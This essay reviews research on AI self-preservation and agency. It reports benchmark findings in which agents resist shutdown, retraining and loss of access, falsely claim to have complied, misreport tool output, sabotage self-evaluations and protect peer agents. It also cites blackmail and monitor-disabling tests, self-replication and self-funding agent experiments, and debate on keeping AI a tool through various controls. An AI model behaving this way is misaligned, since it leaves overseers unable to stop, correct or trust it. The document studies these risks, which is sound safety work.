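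Failing to stop is also much milder than sabotage. In most of the failures on the two benchmark sets, the model issued its next command as if nothing had happened, and the researchers did not carry out those commands. The test shows whether an agent stops on request, but not how far it would go to avoid being stopped.

### Decisions that affect the agent itself

*SURVAIVAL*, a benchmark released by Zhang, Li and colleagues in November 2026, tests what agents do when a person leaves them to make a decision about themselves. These agents could lose much more than the work lost in an interruption. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report a safety incident involving its own dose checks, and filing the report will lead to its permanent removal.

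The benchmark has 142 scenarios that cover nine kinds of decision, including accepting shutdown, accepting retraining, handing work to a replacement, and giving up access or computing power. The researchers wrote 12 of the scenarios by hand and made eight variants of each. A language model wrote the other 34, which the researchers then reviewed.

Each episode lasts up to 20 turns. The agent works with simulated tools, while GPT-4.1-mini plays the person and makes up what the tools return. Another model judges how far the agent went to avoid the step that the person needed. Fixed rules then check the record of tool calls to see whether the step happened. Any resistance counts as self-preservation, even if the agent protests and then complies. (The main judge and a second one agreed on whether there was any in 96.1% of episodes.)

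Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the step never happened.

The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 was close behind at 61% but behaved very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases, for example by misreporting what a tool had returned, and in 46% it interfered directly with the mechanism that would remove it. Haiku rarely did either, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person.

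Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Excluding those cases would lower Haiku's rate from 61% to about 35%. Gemini's behaviour is clearly worse for safety, because a person can answer an agent that asks again but may never find out about a false report.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had the three lowest rates of resistance. The first two sometimes objected or stalled, but never acted covertly or interfered. So resistance doesn't simply increase as models get better, at least in tests like this one.

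Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. Resistance to shutdown, the focus of most earlier experiments, ranked near the middle of the nine kinds of decision. An agent that stops when told to may therefore still try to keep its passwords.

### Which pressures mattered

The 12 handwritten scenarios put the agent under eight pressures at once. Agents showed self-preservation in 30% of these episodes, and in 24% they did so and the step didn't happen. Each variant lowers one pressure and leaves the other seven high. The last column shows how much each variant changed the 24% figure.

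| Pressure | High setting | Lowered setting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Permanent deletion | Restricted mode, with data kept | −12 |
| Need for the agent | The backup has about a 30% chance of covering the work | The work will get done without the agent | −8 |
| Default outcome | The agent must carry out the step | The step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8 |
| Autonomy | The agent has only a goal | The person asks for each of the first steps | −7 |
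| Attitude to risk | The person accepts the harm the agent found | The person puts people's safety first | −7 |
| Realism | Plain description | Exaggerated disaster | −6 |
| The agent's value | Nothing else comes close to it | A better successor is ready | −5, not significant |
| Oversight | Nobody will see what the agent did | A reviewer gets the full log | −4, not significant |

Replacing deletion with restriction halved the rate. This suggests that keeping a copy of an agent's data and settings, and telling the agent about it, would be a fairly easy precaution. It wouldn't work for every model, though. Lowering the stakes cut the rate by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while none of the eight changes had much effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

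The small effect of oversight is surprising, since people often behave better when they think someone is watching. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 9 points to a rise of 1, so oversight may have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

Agents showed self-preservation slightly more often when the step would happen by default than when they had to carry it out themselves (35% compared with 30%), but they were less likely to prevent it. Agents that had to act against themselves could prevent the outcome by doing nothing. When the shutdown was already scheduled, agents had to cancel it, and most only objected.

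### The agent or its task

When agents resisted, they most often cited what would happen to them (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and the effect on other people (19%). An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, but Zhang and colleagues found that the reasons changed with the pressures in a sensible way. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of all episodes in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Ensuring that the work would get done without the agent roughly halved the cases citing the task and left those citing the agent's fate unchanged.

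Better evidence comes from pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences.

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label conversations to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
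| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Mark which services should survive a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

The percentages show how often agents mislabelled the conversations, deliberately gave wrong answers, kept or copied the memory, or protected a service that didn't qualify.

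In the first two pairs, agents resisted more when the consequences fell on them, which loyalty to the task alone can't easily explain. In the third, they mostly protected the clinic. In the fourth, they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Someone who had seen only the version that threatened the agent might have concluded, without enough evidence, that it wanted to survive.

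Where the researchers could read the models' reasoning, it also showed both motives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation in 79 of these episodes, and in 35 of those its reasoning was mainly about its own survival. It told the person about this motive in only 17 of the 35. Kimi K3's reasoning was mostly about the users who depended on it.

Some models also protect other AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents. *SURVAIVAL* included scenarios in which an agent was asked to shut down a related agent, such as its own assistant program or another copy of the same model. When agents resisted in these scenarios, they intervened directly 70% of the time.

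### Cases that looked like compliance

In many of these cases, a person who read only the conversation would have thought that the agent was cooperating. Zhang and colleagues compared what the agents said with what they did in the 1,831 episodes that showed self-preservation:

- In 43%, the agent's words matched its actions, as when it openly refused.
- In 35%, the agent promised to take the step but never did.
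- In 9%, it claimed to have taken a step that it had not taken.
- In 13%, it used the right tool but changed what it submitted, for example by leaving important information out of a report.

The promises and false claims together make up the 43% that looked like compliance. (The separate figures add up to 44% because of rounding.)

An agent can break a promise through lack of ability rather than resistance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents ended the conversation too early because they weren't capable enough. It would help to know how often the same agents promise to do a step that doesn't affect them and then forget it. If an agent breaks 30% of those promises, breaking 35% of the promises that do affect it would be weak evidence of self-preservation.

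Whatever the cause, the person doesn't get what they asked for, so an administrator who tells an agent to shut down should check that it has stopped running rather than rely on its reply. Records of tool calls reveal most broken promises, but they are less useful when an agent has to evaluate itself, because a biased report submitted through the normal tool looks the same in the record as an honest one. In scenarios that asked agents to evaluate themselves, 65% of the cases of self-preservation were covert, and checks of tool calls alone flagged only about a quarter of the cases.

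### From simulations to real use

Researchers designed these scenarios to bring out self-preservation, so a rate of 26.4% doesn't mean that a quarter of working agents are resisting their users. If one session in 10,000 left an agent to decide its own future, and agents resisted in 26.4% of those sessions, resistance would occur in fewer than three of every 100,000 sessions. *SURVAIVAL* can help estimate how often agents resist in such a situation, but not how often the situation arises.

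A model can also comply in every test run and still sometimes resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs that used Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearest instruction. But a model that resisted 0.3% of the time, or about 3,000 times in a million real shutdowns, would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

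In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B identified nearly every episode as a probable test, but still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of the episodes for which the researchers had the models' reasoning. Zhang and colleagues infer that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause. This is plausible, but a model that suspects a test might also show self-preservation because the scenario seems to call for it. To know whether suspecting a test makes self-preservation more or less likely, we would need episodes that the same models took to be real. Biyani and colleagues took a step in this direction by building tests from real developers' sessions. Outside judges found these harder to recognise as tests than the ones built from benchmarks.

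Developers' own results have another weakness because companies can train models to do well on a known test. Chin reports that in May 2026 Anthropic used examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI to reduce blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that its newer models are at or close to zero. This is real progress on blackmail, but Chin also lists other worrying behaviours that Anthropic's researchers found later, such as secretly tampering with code, and argues that removing one bad behaviour doesn't remove what caused it.

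The wording of the goal matters in such tests as well. In its evaluation of OpenAI's o1, published alongside the model's system card in December 2024, Apollo Research gave the model a strongly worded goal and signs that someone would soon replace it. By Chin's account, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests with the strong wording and less than 1% without it.

Simulations are more useful for comparisons. If a model resists half as often when it faces restriction instead of deletion, and the rest of the scenario stays the same, the change probably caused the drop, even if both rates would be far lower in ordinary use. Simulations are least informative about whether a model would succeed in staying on. A simulated agent can keep running because the scenario gives it a tool to cancel the shutdown, but in a data centre an operator can usually cut the power without the agent's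 cooperation.

### Active during a task, idle between tasks

To sustain itself, an agent would also have to notice that it was running out of money or power, even when nobody had given it a task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems separately on how they act with a task and without one. It scores them from 0 (inert) to 5 (sets its own goals) in each of seven areas, including memory, tool use and forming goals. The table shows the average scores.

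| System | During a task | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |

The first three are agents for carrying out tasks. They choose tools, run code and adapt their plans while they work, but schedules determine what they do between tasks. To score 4 or more for idle periods, a system must keep acting on its own without any prompts, schedules or outside events. Only Airi, a companion program, met this requirement.

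This is the work of one independent researcher, who built Airi and gave all the scores. The other systems' scores are based mainly on public documentation from May 2026. Airi also has a timer, but Presgraves argues that the timer only provides computing time, while Airi's internal state determines what it does. A rater who rejected this argument would give Airi at most 2 in the areas affected. If all six of its 4s dropped to 2, its average for idle periods would fall from 3.86 to 2.14.

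The contrast for the three task agents is more convincing because anyone can check it by removing the schedules and waiting. It is also largely a matter of design, since without changing the language model, a developer can add a timer that runs an agent every hour and shows it its bank balance.

The scale has no separate area for upkeep. A companion program might write poems all night and do nothing about an unpaid server bill.

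### Making copies and finding resources

An agent might survive the loss of one server by running on another. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves when asked to.

Palisade cites another evaluation from May 2025, in which agents managed several of the steps needed to spread to other computers, including obtaining computing power from cloud providers, but could not reliably set up deployments that would last without help. Today's models are much more capable, so that failure is weak evidence about what they could do now.

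Copying itself also doesn't make an agent self-maintaining. If a server costs $10 a day, one agent has to find $10 a day, and 20 copies on separate servers have to find $200. Copies protect against the failure of a single machine, but they don't help if nobody pays for the servers.

### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could pay those bills. It ran six agents on existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The agents had long-term memory and access to the internet and payments, but no assigned task. Each started with $600. Every call to the language model reduced the balance, and the researchers treated running out of money as death.

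An agent could therefore last longer by spending less or earning more, and spending less was easier. At first, a timer woke an agent called sami every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. At three cents each, 288 wakings a day would cost $8.64. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

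No agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. On 9 May, about seven weeks into the run, the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. The first sale came in mid-June, when a stranger bought a short book of sami's essays for $5, a third of one day's basic income.

Besides providing money, people created accounts, repaired failures and made software changes that the agents had requested. They also monitored the agents and could stop any of them. Websites often require a phone number or a test meant to keep programs out, so an agent can find it hard to open an account without a person's help.

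Masumori and colleagues blame the agents as well as the internet. They observe that language models good at solving assigned problems are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them persist. The agents wrote essays, built websites and composed over a thousand pieces of music, but little of this brought in money. One agent also accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who the sender was, the kind of mistake that could lose a program the money it has to protect.

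The agents showed some signs of self-maintenance. They changed strategy when posting in bulk got little response, warned one another about a fraudulent job site, and designed a system for moving a copy of an agent to a new computer if the others agreed that its old computer had failed. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to escape the researchers' controls, though they say such a contained experiment can't guarantee safety.

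But the agents did not come up with the aim of survival on their own. The researchers removed an instruction in the underlying software not to pursue self-preservation or seek power, and they told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents started far more of their own activities afterwards, although other changes may have contributed. OpenLife is therefore better evidence about whether agents can support themselves than about whether ordinary agents would try.

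The allowance makes the later weeks harder to interpret because an agent that people always rescue scores close to zero on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, however well it manages its money. For a clearer test, the researchers could withdraw the allowance, use stronger models that might earn more than $5, and separately count how many accounts, repairs and payments still came from people.

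## Can AI be kept a tool?

The OpenLife agents could look for work because researchers had given them memory, internet access and a way to pay for things. Developers could leave these out and sell models that only answer questions. Most leading developers now sell agents as well, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Outsiders could most easily check restrictions on a system's computing power or its access to the world, and would find restrictions on its goals much harder to check.

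### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argues that agents will outperform tools for two reasons. They are more useful, because they don't have to wait for people, and they become more intelligent, because they can choose what to do while learning and computing. (The "wanting" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure from the people who build and buy AI.)

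As an AI system gets faster, its user saves a larger share of the total time by removing human review. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to write a program and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check would save a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in about five minutes, but the whole job still takes 65 minutes. Skipping the check would now make the job about 12 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time.

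Reviewers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

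Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor who reviews a treatment plan also considers which side effects the patient would accept, and that judgement is still needed when the planner improves. But Gwern is right that people who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill to check it.

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a system has to find a glue's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 100°C, to within 0.1°C. It needs about 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 50°C, try 25°C or 75°C next depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough.

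Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A neural network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and learning which moves won.

However, many of these choices never affect anything outside the computer. A network that looks again at part of a photo still only reports what the photo shows, so it remains a tool. When learning does require action, a person can often take it. A tool could suggest each temperature and a chemist could run the ten tests, which would still require less data but would bring back the delay. The argument is stronger for skills that take a huge number of attempts. In Gwern's example, a robot arm that moves at random will probably never grip anything, so it has to keep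 trying variations of its best attempt so far.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also concerns only performance, and some of the extra options that make an agent more capable are harmful.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend being put in charge. If a company asks an AI for the cheapest way to run a warehouse, the AI is itself one of the available resources, so the cheapest plan may be to let it run the warehouse. The managers can refuse, but they will know how much more their choice will cost.

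### An agent made of parts that aren't agents

Turning a tool into an agent doesn't require a new kind of AI. An agent needs a goal, information about its situation, a way to plan and a means of acting, and each of these can come from a different component.

A shop could automate its milk orders with a language model. The shopkeeper writes in a text file that the shop should never run out of milk and should waste as little as possible. A sensor counts the cartons on the shelf. Every evening, a timer sends the file and the count to the model, which replies with an order, such as 40 cartons. A short script then sends the order to the supplier. The file and the sensor can't plan, the script sends whatever it receives, and the model only answers a question. But together they keep the shop stocked without anyone's involvement, so the whole system is an agent.

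Some writers use "planning oracle" for the part that knows the situation and recommends an action, and "passive actor" for the part that supplies the goal and follows the recommendation. A company is similar to a passive actor, with its board of directors as the planning oracle. The company has a legal purpose but can't think, so the board makes the decisions and the company formally carries them out, for instance by appointing a chief executive.

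This arrangement lets anyone read the goal and change it. If the shopkeeper edits the file to ask for oat milk, the model receives a different question the next evening. But training may have given the model goals of its own, which could slant its recommendations, as a commission can slant a financial adviser's.

It is also hard to regulate. Every part of the milk system is harmless and easy to buy, so a ban on selling agents wouldn't stop a shopkeeper from connecting the parts in an afternoon.

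### The record since 2012

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, West asked readers of an online forum how this prediction had turned out (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, 2023).

One of them, JP Addison, thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". AI had become more general than supporters of tools had expected, but it was also "extremely non-agentic". Language models had learned about law, medicine and programming by predicting a fixed collection of text, and they mostly answered questions. Models at this stage support Karnofsky's prediction about what general AI would look like and count against Gwern's claim that tools would be less intelligent. But Karnofsky had also expected a tool to show how it had scored each option, and language models don't work that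 way.

These models already showed signs of agency. Another reader, Habryka, pointed out that they predict the words of people, who are agents, and that a chatbot called Sydney had tried to persuade users not to shut it down. Gwern had once thought the idea that a tool might contain a planner with dangerous goals was mostly theoretical, but took it more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents.

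Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest prediction in the discussion. He would count himself "very wrong" if, five years later, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, for any reason other than an agreement to slow down. With more than a year to go, the most general systems are already more than autocomplete. Coding agents work through hundreds of steps on their own, and customers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI coding applications. Learning on the job is less advanced, since a model's weights usually stay fixed while it works and its scaffold stores the notes.

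People turned existing models into agents by putting them into scaffolds, much as Tallinn had predicted with his "master" program. They did it largely for the money, consistent with Gwern's commercial argument. A reply in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, another copy of West's discussion, observed that people were already doing this as fast as they could. The change was still easy to miss in September 2025, when Grey and Segerie wrote in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that current AI systems "work as tools", though they expected economic incentives to favour agents.

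Developers also began to train models to act by rewarding them for completing tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. This stage of training fits Gwern's argument about intelligence better, because the models improve by trying things and seeing what works. But they start with what they learned from predicting text, so the record suggests that acting adds to a model's abilities but is not the source of most of them.

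### Four ways to hold the line

If the market favours agents, keeping AI a tool will take restrictions. The Scientist AI programme tries to prevent goals from forming, and Hossaini would restrict machines that gather their own energy. The table compares four other approaches.

| Approach | What it restricts | Who could check | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow services | The task each system performs | The operator, or an auditor with the records | A single system that can do a whole job |
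| Liability and computing limits | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent | Courts, regulators and chip makers | The most capable agents, and some scientific progress |
| Limits on agency | How independently and persistently an agent works | Anyone with access to the model's internal activity | Agents that keep going without help |
| Training without the internet | What a model can reach during training | The developer, or an inspector it lets in | Practice on live websites |

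### Narrow services

Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become extremely capable as a collection of services, each with a limited task. In a hospital, one service might read scans, another check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and a third suggest appointment times. Testers could try the prescription service on thousands of cases with known answers, which is much harder to do with a system that accepts any request.

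According to Gwern, Drexler expects narrow tools to win commercially despite the benefits of agency. So far, the success of general language models is evidence against this, since customers use the same model for many different tasks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre supports similar designs but concedes they might take more engineering than one large network.

A collection of narrow services can also be an agent, as the milk system shows, so an auditor would have to test each service and also check how they are connected. Drexler doesn't dismiss this kind of concern. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

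### Liability and limits on computing

Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls most other AI "tool AI". This is broader than the usual meaning of "tool" because it includes self-driving cars, which act without approval but only in a narrow field.

He would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough safety guarantees.

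Suppose an agent would earn a company £50 million a year more than a passive version, but has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage. If victims could prove fault in only one case in ten, the company's expected bill would be £10 million a year, so the agent would still be more profitable. Under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove fault, the expected bill would be £100 million, and the passive version would be more profitable. But if the company had only £1 billion, its expected bill would fall back to £10 million, so liability works worst for the largest disasters. Aguirre recognises that liability can't prevent large-scale risks by itself, and he also wants licensing, court orders to stop dangerous projects and, in some cases, criminal liability for individuals.

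Passivity is also hard to guarantee. Aguirre admits that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are poor at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do, but either approach would sacrifice some of the most useful things people ask AI for.

As a backstop, he proposes capping the computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. A computer running at the maximum speed would take about 116 days to reach the total limit. Regulators could enforce such caps because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and the chips can have security features built in. For example, a regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than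 300 km away.

Chips could also require a licence that runs out unless someone renews it. This would limit self-maintenance, because even a program that paid all its bills would stop when the chip's licence expired. The requirement wouldn't affect programs running on older chips that don't need a licence.

The caps would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If general AI followed the same trend, after five years a developer could match a model at the cap using about 1% of the computation.

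Aguirre accepts that giving up the most capable systems would delay medical advances, and he calls this "a real cost". But he argues that scientists could still achieve a great deal with AI tools. He adds that humanity can build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but people who die of a disease during the delay won't benefit from a later cure.

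*LLMs as a planning overhang* objects to promoting tools while restricting agents. It argues that if people are going to build agents anyway, better tools will make those agents more powerful when they arrive. It even suggests that speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools might be better. That is a risky conclusion to draw from a forecast that restrictions will fail. Still, the objection raises a real difficulty, because every improvement in tools increases the reward for breaking a rule against agents.

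### Turning agency down

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes allowing agents but limiting how agentic they are. It divides agency into three parts: how rigidly a system sticks to its preferences, how much it does without asking for guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

They suggest giving each part a "slider" that runs from −1 to 1. A probe would estimate the current level from the model's internal activity, and software would then shift that activity:

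*h ← h + αv*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer of the network, *v* is the direction associated with a trait such as persistence, and *α* is the size of the shift. If the probe read 0.8 and the limit was 0.2, the software would adjust *α* until the reading fell to 0.2. Regulators could set different limits for different industries, insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings, and governments could ban agents with readings above some level.

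Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the idea on agents. They build on earlier work that used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Persistence may be harder to isolate. Arghal and colleagues showed with mazes that reading a goal from a model's activity doesn't guarantee that editing one layer will change what the model does. A probe's reading could therefore fall without the agent becoming less persistent, so an inspector would also have to check the agent's behaviour.

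If the sliders worked, they would address a real problem. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 caused trouble partly because it kept looking for ways around obstacles. But the same persistence helps a coding agent fix a bug after its first three attempts fail. An agent with low readings could still do a lot of damage with an administrator's password, because none of the sliders measures what the agent can access.

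### Training without the internet

OpenAI has directly restricted what its models can reach. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) reported in October that the company decided to cut off access after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use within the company and release to the public.

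The internet restriction applies to training. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output then ends within 35 seconds. An agent that issued ten commands a second could still issue 350 in that time, and the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. The disconnected network therefore matters more than the ability to order a stop, because it limits what those commands can affect.

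A model trained this way can still practise on simulated websites or saved copies of real ones, but these won't contain everything it will encounter on the real internet. The restriction also does little to keep the model a tool after release, because customers can connect it to whatever they like.

This restriction is easier to verify than a limit on agency because an inspector could check a network's connections without knowing anything about a model's goals. For now, the public mostly has to trust the company's account. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If outside inspectors could read those documents and examine the network, they could catch a forgotten connection before a model found it.
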